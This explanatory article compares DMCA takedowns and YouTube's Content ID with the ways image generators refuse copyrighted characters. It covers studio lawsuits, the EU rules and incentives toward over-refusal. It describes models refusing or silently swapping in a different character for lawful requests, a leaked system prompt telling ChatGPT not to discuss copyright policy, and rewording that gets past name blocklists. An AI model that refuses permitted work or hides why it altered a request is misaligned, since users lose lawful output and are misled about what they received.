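# Whose complaints shape what generative models refuse to produce

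## Takedown notices, filters and model refusals

Generative AI models produce text, images, video and music in response to written requests, called prompts. Most companies that offer these models refuse some requests. A service may decline to draw a film character, print the lyrics of a hit song or imitate a singer's voice, often because someone else owns the rights. Refusals of this kind are new, but since the late 1990s, websites that host other people's uploads have removed material when rights holders complained. (A rights holder is a person or company that owns a copyright or the right to control a likeness, or an agent acting for one.) Film studios, record labels and publishers did much to shape that older system through complaints and lawsuits. Whether they are now shaping what models refuse is disputed, partly over how the two systems work.

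### What copyright leaves free

Copyright gives the owner of a book, film, picture or song the exclusive right to copy, adapt, distribute and perform it. When protection ends, the work enters the public domain, and anyone may use it without permission. In the United States, the first Mickey Mouse cartoons, from 1928, entered the public domain in 2024, but later versions of the character did not. Fair use is a US doctrine that permits some unauthorised uses of copyrighted works for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and teaching. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* lists the four factors that courts weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Parody often qualifies because it has to borrow from its target, but it is not automatically fair use. European law has no general fair use exception.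 Instead, it allows specific uses, including quotation, caricature, parody and pastiche (Homar, 2023, *Algorithmic Enforcement of Copyright*).

Copyright protects works, not styles, so anyone may paint in the manner of a living painter as long as they don't copy the paintings. This line is harder to draw for characters, because copyright can cover a recognisable character apart from any single picture of it.

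A service that stops material the law allows is over-blocking. One that lets infringing material through is under-blocking.

### One takedown notice

If a photographer finds her picture on a stranger's blog, Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, gives the blog's host a strong reason to remove it. The section creates safe harbours, under which a host that meets certain conditions owes no damages for infringement by its users. The host must name an agent to receive complaints, have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and remove material promptly after receiving a valid notice. The law doesn't require the host to act on a notice, but a host that ignores one loses the protection and may have to defend an infringement claim in court without it.

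The photographer's notice has to identify her picture and the page where the copy appears. She signs it, adds her contact details and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use. Under the statute in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the penalty of perjury applies to her statement that she is entitled to act for the owner, but not to her belief that the blogger infringed. The host then takes the picture down and tells the blogger, without first having to decide who is right. The blogger cannot sue the host over a removal made in good faith, so long as the host follows the remaining steps.

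If the blogger thinks the removal was a mistake, he can send a counter-notice. He has to give his name, address and telephone number, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and declare under penalty of perjury that he believes in good faith the removal was an error. His oath, unlike the photographer's, therefore covers the merits of the dispute. The host forwards the counter-notice to the photographer and puts the picture back after 10 to 14 business days, unless she reports that she has filed a lawsuit. Either party can owe damages for knowingly making a material misrepresentation.

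Few uploaders send a counter-notice. WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016) summarises a study in which Jennifer Urban, Brianna Schofield and Joe Karaganis interviewed 29 online services. Many of the services had never received a counter-notice, and most of the smaller ones said they removed material even when they doubted the claim, to avoid liability.

### One Content ID claim

The takedown process under Section 512 starts with a complaint about something already online. An upload filter, which compares what users upload with files from rights holders, can act before anyone complains. Many platforms added filters voluntarily, partly because of the volume of notices and the threat of liability. The best-known filter is YouTube's Content ID.

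YouTube limits Content ID to applicants who own exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that users frequently upload, according to its *How Content ID works*. A record label that qualifies supplies a copy of a song, called a reference file. YouTube makes a digital fingerprint from the file, and its software compares every new upload with that fingerprint. The label chooses in advance whether to block matching videos, run advertisements on them and collect the money, or only track how many people watch. This choice can vary by country and by how much of the song appears. The label can also have doubtful matches sent to its own staff for review. Otherwise, its settings apply to each matching video without anyone looking at it.

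Suppose a music teacher uploads a lesson that plays part of the song while she explains its harmony. Content ID finds the match, the label's policy blocks the video, and YouTube emails her about the claim. She can see who made the claim, and she disputes it as fair use. The dispute goes to the label, which has 30 days to answer. The label can release the claim, let it lapse by not replying, or reinstate it. It can also file a formal removal request, which takes the video down and puts a copyright strike on her channel. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* explains that the company leaves the decision to the claimant because it does not know who has licensed what and cannot determine what counts as fair use.

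If the label reinstates the claim, the teacher may be able to appeal, and the label then has seven days to respond. YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* describes a shortcut that lets the owner of a blocked video skip the first dispute and start with the appeal. If the label rejects the appeal, it has to file a removal request to keep the video down. Section 512 then applies again, so the teacher can send a counter-notice, and the video returns unless the label sues. Without the shortcut, she may wait 37 days for the label's two answers before the statutory 10 to 14 business days begin.

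### Six places where a model can refuse

Suppose someone asks a chat service for a picture of SpongeBob SquarePants repairing a bicycle. The character dates from 1999 and is still under copyright. A refusal is any way a model, or the service around it, declines to produce what the user asked for. Developers call the measures that cause refusals guardrails, and they can place them at several points between collecting the training material and delivering the picture.

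Two of these points come before the user types anything. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) describes a supply chain in which creative works go into datasets, developers train models on those datasets, and further adjustment, called alignment, continues before and after release. If a developer left cartoon stills out of the dataset, the model would draw some sort of yellow sponge, and the user would probably assume the model was weak. The developer could also train the model to avoid drawing the character, and the user might then get a picture of something else.

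Users may get an acceptable picture in place of a forbidden one more often than an open refusal. OpenAI tested its safeguards with prompts written to provoke forbidden pictures involving sexual content, violence and similar matters, and published the results in a safety document, the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, in September 2026. One version of the model returned an acceptable picture 77.0% of the time, and the safeguards blocked 21.9% of the attempts. OpenAI reported no separate figure for copyright, so the proportions for cartoon characters could be quite different.

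The third place is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer puts before each conversation and normally hides. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) reproduces what appear to be ChatGPT's instructions for DALL-E, an earlier image generator. They told ChatGPT to rewrite any prompt about a copyrighted character to describe a different one, and ended with "Do not discuss copyright policies in responses." A blogger got ChatGPT to output this text in early 2024, so the wording may be inexact. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) gives an example in which the prompt "Mario" was rewritten as a request for a fictional character inspired by classic video games. A user who asked for SpongeBob might get some other cheerful sea creature, with no explanation.

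A list of blocked names is cruder, since it stops a prompt containing "SpongeBob" but misses one that asks for a square yellow sponge in brown trousers. Such a list can also block requests that copyright allows. Copyright doesn't protect style, but in 2025 OpenAI began refusing requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* described the result as a block on artists' names that left the styles of whole studios available.

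A prompt filter assesses the whole request, so it can also catch the yellow sponge. At OpenAI, a language model checks each request against company policy before the image generator receives it, and a second model then checks the text together with any pictures the user supplied. Someone has to decide what such a filter looks for. *InGuard* (2026), a guardrail built by researchers, grades prompts on a scale that has separate levels for only five characters: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob. SpongeBob's friend Patrick Star falls under a level for associated characters, and Batman and Pikachu fall under one for all other copyrighted content.

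The output filter runs last, checking the finished picture and discarding it if it fails. OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card describes an equivalent for video that checks the frames and a transcript of the sound.

Developers seldom publish how long it takes to change any of this after a complaint. Judging by the work involved, the differences are large:

| Where the refusal happens | Likely time to change it | What the user notices |
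|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months, since it takes a new model | A poor likeness |
| Trained behaviour | Weeks or longer, for more training and testing | A different picture, or a refusal in the model's own words |
| System prompt | Hours, for an edit to a text | Often a different picture |
| List of blocked names | Minutes to hours | A sudden stop, which rewording may get round |
| Prompt filter | Hours if it follows a written policy, weeks if it needs retraining | An error message before any picture appears |
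| Output filter | Much the same as a prompt filter | An error message after a wait |

Error messages seldom show which layer blocked a request, and they may not give a reason. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update* reports that when a reporter asked ChatGPT in 2025 to redraw the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road*, the reply cited copyrighted content as the obstacle. In *API Issue*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a software developer reported receiving only a notice that the "safety system" had rejected the request, with an address to contact.

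Researchers also struggle to establish why models refuse prompts. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen image models in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Some prompts named the subject and others only described it. The three models that refused most, two from Amazon and one from Runway, turned down about 80% of the prompts with a name. They refused descriptions between a fifth and a half as often. A list of names backed by an image check would produce that gap, but the team could not confirm this explanation because the error codes specified only "content moderation". The models seldom refused prompts about celebrities, yet they produced fewer recognisable celebrities than characters or logos. Developers may have removed famous faces from the training data,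 or the descriptions may have been too generic to identify anyone.

The three models that the team downloaded and ran on its own machines refused no requests. Such open-weight models keep what they learned in training, but the developer's filters stay on the developer's servers, and a complaint made after release cannot change the copies people already have. All fourteen models produced some recognisable characters, people or logos. The number is less certain because the team identified them with image-recognition software that was right on only about 68% of its test images. Everyone on the team works for Sony, which is itself a large rights holder.

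### An upload has a defender

The music teacher has a finished video, so anyone can compare it with the song and ask how much she took and for what purpose. She knows who claimed it, the claimant has deadlines to meet, and she still has the file even while YouTube blocks the video. The person who asked for SpongeBob has none of this. Nobody can tell whether the picture would have been a parody or a plain copy for a T-shirt. A prompt filter acts before there is a work, so nobody can assess how much the work takes or how it affects a market. An output filter can examine a picture, but that picture exists only briefly on the company's servers and the user never sees it.

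There is no equivalent of the counter-notice here either, because the service has removed nothing the user posted. No claimant appears, even if an old complaint put a name on the list. A user who receives a substitute picture may not realise there was anything to object to.

Urban, Schofield and Karaganis could examine about 4,000 takedown notices because the Lumen Database, a public archive, keeps copies. Each notice lists a sender, a work and a target. Refusals leave no public record like this, so outsiders who want to connect one with a complaint have to work from lawsuits, company announcements and tests like the one Hoag and colleagues ran.

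## The view that large rights holders will shape refusals as they shaped platform filters

Some legal scholars and digital-rights groups expect model refusals to develop much as upload filters did, even without a law listing what a model may not draw. A large rights holder can complain at little expense, and its lawsuits can cost an AI company a lot of money. A user who is refused a lawful picture has little to threaten the company with, so the company will tend to refuse when in doubt.

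De Cock (2025) made this comparison in *From Upload to Output Filters*, which attacked a draft European rule for AI developers. She lobbies for technology companies as well as non-profits, so some of her clients may have a stake in the issue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, wrote in its review of 2025 that rights holders were stepping up efforts to control fair uses, including through state AI laws and technical standards. Most of the supporting evidence comes from platforms, which have worked under these incentives since 1998.

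### How YouTube came to build a filter

In the early years of Section 512, people wrote most takedown notices by hand. Google received 734 notices between March 2002 and August 2005, according to a study that Erickson and Kretschmer cite in their review of the research. By June 2021 it had received more than 5 billion requests to remove links from its search results. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one notice can list many links, but the volume did grow, and software explains much of the growth. From about 2009, large rights holders and the firms working for them sent notices in bulk, and services had to automate their replies. In one sample, a single sender accounted for 65% of the notices.

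YouTube had come under pressure before that, in September 2006, when the head of Universal Music said publicly that YouTube and MySpace owed the label tens of millions of dollars. Within weeks YouTube signed licences with Universal and other labels and promised them a system for identifying their material. Viacom, which owned MTV and Nickelodeon, reached no such deal. In February 2007 it sent YouTube a takedown notice covering about 100,000 clips, and YouTube removed nearly all of them by the next business day. Viacom sued in March anyway, asking for more than $1 billion.

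Removing clips on request might not have been enough to protect YouTube. As the legal scholar Goodyear explains, Section 512 also denies protection to a host that can control the infringement and profits directly from it. Viacom argued that YouTube was such a host. Google, which had bought YouTube in late 2006, began testing a video-matching system in June 2007 and launched what became Content ID that October.

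A federal judge ruled for YouTube in 2010, an appeals court sent part of the case back in 2012, and the judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013. The companies settled in 2014, when the filter had already been running for years. The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson (2025) attributes YouTube's win to its compliance with the takedown procedure, even though its officials had been contemptuous.

Viacom lost in court against YouTube, but the industry still got a filter that no US statute required, which is why this episode matters most to people who expect the same from AI companies. The lawsuit was not the only cause, however. Before Viacom sued, YouTube had already promised the record labels a matching system, in deals that also let it keep popular music on the site. Legal threats and licensing deals both gave YouTube reasons to build the filter, and nobody can say how good it would have been,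 or how soon it would have come, without the lawsuit.

Section 512 gives hosts a reason not to look for infringement, because they can lose their protection if they find some and leave it up. Google nevertheless spent more than $100 million on Content ID. Grosse Ruse-Khan (2020), in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, suggests that platforms acted partly because they had watched lawsuits destroy the file-sharing services Napster and Grokster, wanted good relations with content owners, and expected stricter laws. He gives most weight to money, since YouTube keeps a share of the advertising revenue from claimed videos.

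Other platforms followed, including Facebook, which built a tool called Rights Manager. *Copyright Content Moderation in the EU* (Quintais, Mezei and colleagues, 2022) describes it alongside Content ID and Audible Magic, a matching service that platforms can buy. Grosse Ruse-Khan reported in 2020 that TikTok offered rights holders no automated tool and relied on licensed music instead. A year later, the platform appeared to be setting up a filter.

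### Europe requires what platforms had already built

Article 17 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive made the voluntary filter close to mandatory. Earlier law generally held a platform responsible for its users' infringements only if it contributed to them or failed to act once it knew. Under Article 17, a large sharing platform infringes copyright itself when it makes a user's unlicensed upload available. To avoid liability, it must show that it made "best efforts" to get a licence and to keep out works that rights holders had identified in advance, and that it removed works they reported and tried to stop them from being uploaded again.

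Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the core of the article, arguing that it forced platforms to filter everything and so restricted free expression. In case C-401/19, decided in April 2022, the court agreed that the article in effect requires automatic filters and that filters limit expression, but upheld it because of the safeguards for users. The main safeguard, as Brieske and Peukert explain in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect*, is that platforms cannot be required to block material in advance if judging its lawfulness takes an "independent assessment". A filter may therefore block a plain copy of a film, but should let a possible parody through, and the rights holder can then complain.

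Germany tried to turn this into rules that software can follow. Under its 2021 law, a non-commercial upload goes online by default if it combines less than half of someone's work with other material and borrows no more than 15 seconds of film or sound, or 160 characters of text. A user who borrows more, but still less than half, can flag the upload as lawful, and it goes online while the rights holder decides whether to object.

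Brieske and Peukert examined whether platforms changed their rules in response to the law. They collected 514 documents from eight services, including YouTube, TikTok and Pinterest, before and after it took effect in August 2021. Six of the services already offered rights holders automated matching, and TikTok seemed to be preparing it, which left Twitter as the only exception. The published rules changed little afterwards, and most of the changes concerned the filters. Platforms may do things they don't publish, but on this evidence most had built the matching tools rights holders wanted before the law required them, and were slower to introduce the measures meant for users.

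### Four premises

The argument from this history to model refusals rests on four claims about costs:

1. Complaining costs a large rights holder little.
2. Ignoring a complaint can cost the company a great deal.
3. Wrongly refusing a user costs the company almost nothing.
4. The user who gets the refusal rarely objects.

Rights holders can complain to platforms with little effort because software finds the matches and fills in the forms. Mistakes seldom bring a penalty. A US appeals court ruled in 2015 that the sender of a takedown notice must first consider fair use. *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) explains that the ruling has changed little because the user has to prove that the sender acted in bad faith, which means proving what the sender was thinking.

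Rights holders can use software to search YouTube for copies of a song, but not to search other people's conversations with a chatbot. A studio can test a model with its own prompts for a few cents each, which shows what the model can produce but not how often users ask for it. The studio then needs to write to only a few companies. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) cites research finding that rights holders already concentrate on global services rather than local ones. The first premise therefore holds for models too, although a studio's lawyers cannot send millions of letters.

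Ignoring a rights holder's letter could be expensive. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) points out that if a model reproduces a protected work on request, the company that runs the service may be liable wherever the user received the output. A German publisher can therefore sue a Californian company in a German court. A licence or fair use ruling that covers the training doesn't settle whether the output infringes.

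### An illustration: one picture at four cents

The figures here are an illustration, not an estimate for any real service. Suppose a service earns four cents from a picture and cares only about money. Let *p* be the chance that the picture leads to a successful claim, *C* the cost of that claim and *v* what the service loses by refusing. It refuses when

*p* × *C* > *v*

and the break-even chance is *v* ÷ *C*.

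In the United States, copyright owners who registered their work in time can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Juries sometimes award large sums. In a case over music shared by customers of the internet provider Cox, the jury awarded $1 billion, which Samuelson puts at about $100,000 per work. An appeals court later overturned the award.

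| Cost of one successful claim | Chance above which refusing pays |
|---|---|
| $750 (statutory minimum) | 1 in 18,750 |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | 1 in 750,000 |
| $100,000 (Cox verdict, per work) | 1 in 2.5 million |
| $150,000 (maximum for wilful infringement) | 1 in 3.75 million |

Even at the minimum, one lost claim costs as much as the revenue from 18,750 pictures. A service that accepted the figures in this table would refuse almost anything resembling a cartoon character.

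The table makes the argument look stronger than it is, because statutory damages apply to each work, not each copy. If a million users ask for the same character from a single work, the service earns $40,000, so a single $30,000 award would not make refusing worthwhile even if the claim were certain to succeed. With a $150,000 award, refusing is worthwhile only if the chance of losing is above roughly 27%.

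If fighting and losing the case also costs $3 million in legal fees, the break-even chance falls to about 1.3%. The service probably loses less than four cents when it refuses, because a subscriber who misses one picture usually keeps paying the monthly fee. If the real loss is a tenth as large, the break-even chance falls further, to about 0.13%, or 1 in 790.

So the second premise still holds, but it depends less on the headline damages than on who can afford to bring a serious lawsuit. A freelance illustrator with a registered drawing can claim the same statutory sums as a studio, but she is less likely to sue, so the company has less reason to worry about her. A court order to withdraw a model could also cost the company far more than anything in the table.

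### What a wrongful refusal costs

A platform risks very little when it wrongly removes content, since the law protects removals made in good faith and a single angry uploader has little influence. Balkinization's *Why there is no due process online* (2019) calls the result a "rational bias towards over-removal". Geddes (2020), in *Meet Your New Overlords*, likewise blames the 1998 Act for "perverse incentives" to over-police.

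Google's handling of "right to be forgotten" requests shows that the bias is not inevitable. European law lets people ask search engines to remove outdated or irrelevant results about them. Google contests many of these requests, sometimes in court, but has been less careful with copyright notices. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, who study takedowns, suggest that Google contests the removal requests because complete search results are its product.

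An image generator could fall on either side of that line. Customers pay for the pictures and can go to a competitor if they get too many refusals, so AI companies have a stronger reason to resist rights holders than YouTube has over one video among billions. But a service that silently substitutes a different character may not lose any customers. The models that Hoag and colleagues tested refused at very different rates, which suggests that the incentives leave companies a good deal of choice.

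Filtering also looks easy. AI as Normal Technology's *Generative AI’s end-run around copyright won’t be resolved by the courts* argues that a classifier for copyrighted characters is trivial to build, since ChatGPT could already recognise the characters in a set of infringing pictures. "Trivial" is too strong for a filter that has to work in practice, because none of the models in the Hoag test stopped everything, though a company that refuses too much does not need an accurate filter.

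Uploaders send counter-notices for less than 1% of removals on many services, and Geddes reports that YouTube users dispute fewer than 1% of Content ID claims. Many of those claims are surely correct. Uploaders may leave others unchallenged because the video isn't worth the trouble, or because they assume the claimant knows the law, expect the platform to ignore the dispute, or fear retaliation. Studies of takedown notices find errors in far more than 1% of them, so agreement with the claims can't be the only reason uploaders rarely object.

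Someone whose prompt is refused can reword it or open another service in seconds, which is far easier than sending a counter-notice. Model users may therefore push back more often than uploaders do, but in ways that never reach the company as complaints. The company would notice cancelled subscriptions, though probably not the reason for them.

### A game with mazes

Real platforms differ too much for anyone to isolate the effect of their incentives, so Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, built the incentives into a game. They recruited 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and paired them, one as the platform and the other as the person who had posted something. The students knew each other only as players A and B, and the instructions didn't link the game to online platforms.

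The platform player had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. Answering yes meant taking the material down, and answering no meant leaving it up. Half the mazes had a solution. Both players started each round with 10 tokens, and a takedown cost the poster 4. If the platform player left up something that should have come down, the chance of losing all earnings from that set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points. A wrongful takedown carried no such risk. The poster could spend 2 tokens on a protest, but it had only a 25% chance of getting through, and a successful one cost the platform player at most 1 token.

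A platform player who can't solve the maze in time should always choose the takedown. Leaving the material up is wrong half the time, and each error carries a 10% risk of losing about 50 tokens, so the expected loss is around 2.5 tokens. A takedown risks at most a quarter of a token.

The students moved towards that answer as they gained experience. In the first 15 rounds, platform players got 28% of decisions wrong, and 59% of those errors were wrongful takedowns. In the last 15 rounds, they got 42% wrong, and 72% of those errors were wrongful takedowns. By then they were removing more than half of the material that should have stayed up. Posters protested against 20% of takedowns early on and 12% later. In the last 15 rounds, only one platform player changed a decision after a protest.

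For 76 of the students, the second half of the game added an outside body that settled disputes and never made a mistake. A poster paid 5 tokens to appeal and received 8 after winning, while the platform player had to cover the costs. Posters now contested 44% of takedowns, and 75% of cases ended correctly, compared with 58% in the group without appeals. The platform players' first decisions did not become significantly more accurate overall. Most of the improvement came from the appeals themselves.

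The experiment is good evidence that these incentives cause over-removal, because the researchers assigned students to the two versions at random and the appeal option changed the outcome. It can't show that AI companies face the same incentives. Fiala and Husovec designed the game so that over-removal never hurt the platform directly, and they acknowledge that it sometimes does hurt real providers.

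In 2004 a researcher named Nas posted an out-of-copyright 1871 text by the Dutch writer Multatuli with ten Dutch internet providers, then sent them complaints from an invented copyright owner. Seven removed or blocked the text, although the page stated that it was in the public domain.

Scholars often call this pattern collateral censorship: the state makes one party liable for what another says, and the liable party suppresses lawful speech to protect itself. Fiala and Husovec also use "delegated enforcement", since the company does work that courts would otherwise do. Jennifer Urban and her co-authors use "DMCA-plus" for measures such as Content ID that go beyond what the 1998 Act requires. Collateral censorship fits models less well than platforms, because the company's own software makes the picture and it is debatable whose speech a refusal suppresses. Geddes's point that automated decisions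 move the power to judge fair use from courts to companies fits better, since a user who never gets the picture has nothing to defend before a judge.

### From uploads to outputs

So far, AI companies' incentives come mostly from ordinary copyright law, but several proposals would bring them closer to the incentives that produced upload filters. The rule De Cock attacked was in the second draft of a code of practice for developers under the EU's AI Act. Under that rule, developers would make "best efforts", the same phrase as in Article 17, to stop their models from memorising works so closely that they produce recognisable copies. De Cock read this as a call for output filters. She argued that they would be harder to justify than upload filters, because a chatbot's answer is normally private and a filter acts before anyone has used the result for parody or criticism. The final code, published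 in July 2025, calls for proportionate technical safeguards against infringing outputs and a contact point where rights holders can complain.

In the United States, Ben Anderson has proposed making a developer's liability depend on whether it could reasonably have done more to prevent infringement. Courts could consider whether the developer filtered prompts and outputs and cut off repeat infringers. Developers would then have good reason to install filters, much as hosts remove material to keep their protection from liability under Section 512.

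The NO FAKES bill would go further by giving people a federal right over digital replicas of their voices and likenesses. EFF (2025) notes that the bill's safe harbour copies the takedown system of the 1998 Act. A service that received a notice would have to remove the replica and, under the later version of the bill, keep it from returning. According to the libertarian Cato Institute (2026), damages would start at $25,000 per work for a platform that acted in good faith and reach $750,000 for one that didn't. At the higher rate, damages for 1,334 works would exceed $1 billion. The Cato Institute expects platforms, especially smaller ones, to comply with notices without checking them.

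The bill also covers tools whose main purpose is making unauthorised replicas. That should exclude general image generators, but EFF worries that an allegation alone could put a developer at risk. It also suspects that some large technology companies accept the bill because new competitors would struggle to afford compliance. If so, the companies best able to resist rights holders may not want to. In June 2026 EFF joined the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups in warning senators of a "heckler's veto", where anyone could suppress lawful speech by complaining about it.

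A Senate committee advanced the bill that month anyway, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported.

### Content ID mostly pays

However, Content ID usually leaves videos up. In 2017, rights holders chose to run advertisements on the videos in 90% of their claims, according to Google figures that Grosse Ruse-Khan cites, and YouTube paid them more than $1.8 billion in the year to September 2018. The music teacher's lesson would more likely have stayed online and earned money for the label. If models followed this precedent closely, the usual result would be paid permission rather than refusal.

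Each of Content ID's three settings has a possible counterpart in a model. Blocking corresponds to a refusal. With tracking, the service would make the picture and tell the owner how many people had asked for the character. With the paid option, it would make the picture and pay the owner a fee or a share of its subscription income. A filter that can recognise requests for SpongeBob could be used to bill for them as well as to refuse them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested revenue sharing of this kind for the video app Sora in 2025.

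A generated picture, however, leaves less money to share with rights holders than a popular YouTube video does. A popular video can carry advertisements for years, and YouTube keeps perhaps 40% to 50% of what claimed videos earn. A generated picture may have only one viewer, and the four cents it brings in must first cover the computing.

On YouTube, a label can look at a finished video before deciding what to do with it, but a studio that licenses a character to a model's developer agrees to pictures that don't exist yet. The studio will want to exclude some of them, such as SpongeBob with a gun or in a political advertisement. A licence could therefore replace one blanket refusal with a longer list of specific ones that the studio would help write.

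Payment doesn't settle whether a use is lawful either. Grosse Ruse-Khan objects that an owner has no legal basis for earning money from a video that falls under a copyright exception. Charging users for every SpongeBob a model generates would raise the same problem, because some users would be paying for parodies that need no permission.

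## The view of studios, publishers and performers that refusals enforce existing rights

Rights holders argue that guardrails make a service obey existing copyright law. They say copyright lets a character's owner decide who may copy it, so a user who asks for SpongeBob never had a right to the picture and loses nothing when the service refuses.

The fullest statement of the position is Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), filed against the image generator Midjourney in a California federal court. The studios had first written to the company, asking it to stop copying their characters or at least to adopt the filters that other services used. By their account, Midjourney told Disney in December 2024 that it was reviewing the letter, then wrote nothing more, and it never answered Universal. In April 2025, Midjourney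 released a new version that still generated images of the characters.

### Who makes the picture

Earlier suits against AI developers were mostly about training. The studios object to training too, but they focus more on what the model produces, as Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) explains. Even if a court ruled that Midjourney could lawfully train on *Star Wars*, the studios would still have a claim over new pictures of Darth Vader.

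Given the prompt "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX", Midjourney returned a detailed picture of Yoda, including the ears, robe and face that the prompt didn't describe. Disney and Universal conclude that Midjourney itself copies, displays and distributes the character, like "a virtual vending machine". That would make the company directly liable, meaning liable for its own infringement. Direct infringement doesn't require proof that the company knew about any particular picture.

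Midjourney replies that it makes new works in response to users' prompts, using patterns learned from its training material, much as an artist does. It also says that it can't police tens of millions of users, including the studios, and relies on rights owners to send notices. It has some support from a 2008 US appeals court decision that cable customers, rather than the cable company, made the copies when they recorded programmes on the company's equipment. Robert Rosenberg, an entertainment lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Government, thinks Midjourney differs from YouTube, which hosted what users uploaded, because Midjourney created the picture.

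The studios' best examples are pictures of characters that the prompt didn't name. "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man, and the word "Pixar" produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* A user who asked only for a superhero is hard to hold responsible for copying Spider-Man. The studios' argument is weaker when the user describes a character in detail or uploads a film still for the model to imitate.

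The studios also claim secondary liability, or liability for another person's infringement, in case the court decides that subscribers do the copying. They say Midjourney could control its subscribers and profited from their copying, and that it knowingly helped them.

### Permission before use

When OpenAI launched its video app Sora 2 in 2025, it required owners to opt out if they didn't want their characters to appear. Disney answered that it "is not required to 'opt out'" to keep its rights, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, called for "immediate and decisive action" against infringement on the app. Warner Bros. Discovery complained that characters from *Rick and Morty* were getting past the guardrails.

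The studios also objected to the effort that opting out required. OpenAI didn't accept a blanket request covering everything a studio owned, so each studio had to list its material item by item. Under a general opt-out rule, studios would have to do this again for every new service, and small owners might not hear about a service until after their work had appeared on it.

Section 512 leaves it to owners to find and report infringing uploads. Rights holders can answer that Congress wrote that rule for material that users supply, while a generator makes the material itself. Lawyers disagree about whether the safe harbour could cover a company like Midjourney. If it doesn't, the company can't demand a notice for each picture before acting.

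However, fair use needs no permission, so a strict opt-in rule would let an owner veto a lawful parody. Some early Sora videos showed SpongeBob in a police traffic stop or dressed as a Nazi. An owner has obvious reasons to dislike such videos, but embarrassing the owner doesn't make a video infringing. Some of the uses that owners most want to prevent may also have a plausible claim to be satire.

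### What a generated picture replaces

Disney and Universal license their characters to companies that make games, clothes and colouring books. These companies pay fees and accept limits on how they use the characters. Disney and Universal complain that Midjourney does neither and so competes unfairly with the companies that do. At the time of the suit, Midjourney's cheapest plan cost $10 a month for roughly 200 pictures.

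Music publishers have made a similar argument about text. Concord, Universal Music's publishing arm and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics that its chatbot Claude reproduced. Lyrics websites pay for licences to print the same words, so the publishers argue that a chatbot that prints them without a licence undercuts an existing market.

The market for characters in AI products is less settled. Carter (2026), in *Midjourney Thinks Hollywood Should Fess Up About Using AI*, reports that Disney announced a deal in late 2025 to bring hundreds of its characters to Sora, but the plan collapsed after OpenAI shut the app down. The deal showed that a studio was willing to license characters to a generator, but it is weaker evidence of what a licence is worth, because it also involved Disney investing $1 billion in OpenAI.

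Lost licensing income bears on the market factor in fair use. In a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, the Supreme Court also gave weight to whether the new use served the same purpose as the original. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. Photographers also earn money by licensing such pictures to magazines. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a group representing copyright owners, relies on that decision in a brief against OpenAI. By the same reasoning, a generated image of Elsa on a party invitation serves much the same purpose as licensed artwork.

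The licensing argument doesn't apply to real parody. In 1994 the Supreme Court observed that owners seldom license mockery of their own work, so they can't count the missing fees as harm. Much fan work has a weaker claim to fair use than parody, because it celebrates the original without commenting on it. To show the demand for infringing pictures, Disney and Universal reproduce Reddit posts by Midjourney users, whom they did not sue. The posts include "The Life of Shrek Beyond the Swamp", "Institutionalization of minions" and one of a damaged Stormtrooper that had received 22 votes and one comment.

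A fan who posts a picture for free may have a better fair use claim than a company that charges for making it. In 1996 an appeals court refused to let a commercial copy shop rely on the educational purposes of the students who bought its course packs. The studios can argue that Midjourney likewise cannot rely on its users' purposes. If courts agree, a service might have to refuse to make a picture that the fan could lawfully have drawn by hand.

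### Filtering nudity and filtering characters

Midjourney already blocks some prompts, and its rules prohibit nudity, hate speech, real-world violence, misleading content about public figures and imagery that might be culturally insensitive. Disney and Universal argue that a company able to stop these pictures could also block images of Darth Vader by filtering prompts or outputs. They add that competitors already do this. Charles Rivkin, who heads the Motion Picture Association, made a similar complaint in February 2026, saying that ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 "operates without meaningful safeguards against infringement" (Mann, 2026, *MPA’s Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement*).

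The comparison shows that Midjourney can filter images, which helps the studios prove that it controls what its service produces, but it doesn't show that a filter could tell lawful pictures from unlawful ones. Nudity is visible in the picture, while fair use depends partly on things outside it, such as whether the user edits the image before using it. Yelena Ambartsumian, another lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Government, said that judging whether an output infringes "is not so simple", though she thought that filters would improve Midjourney's legal position.

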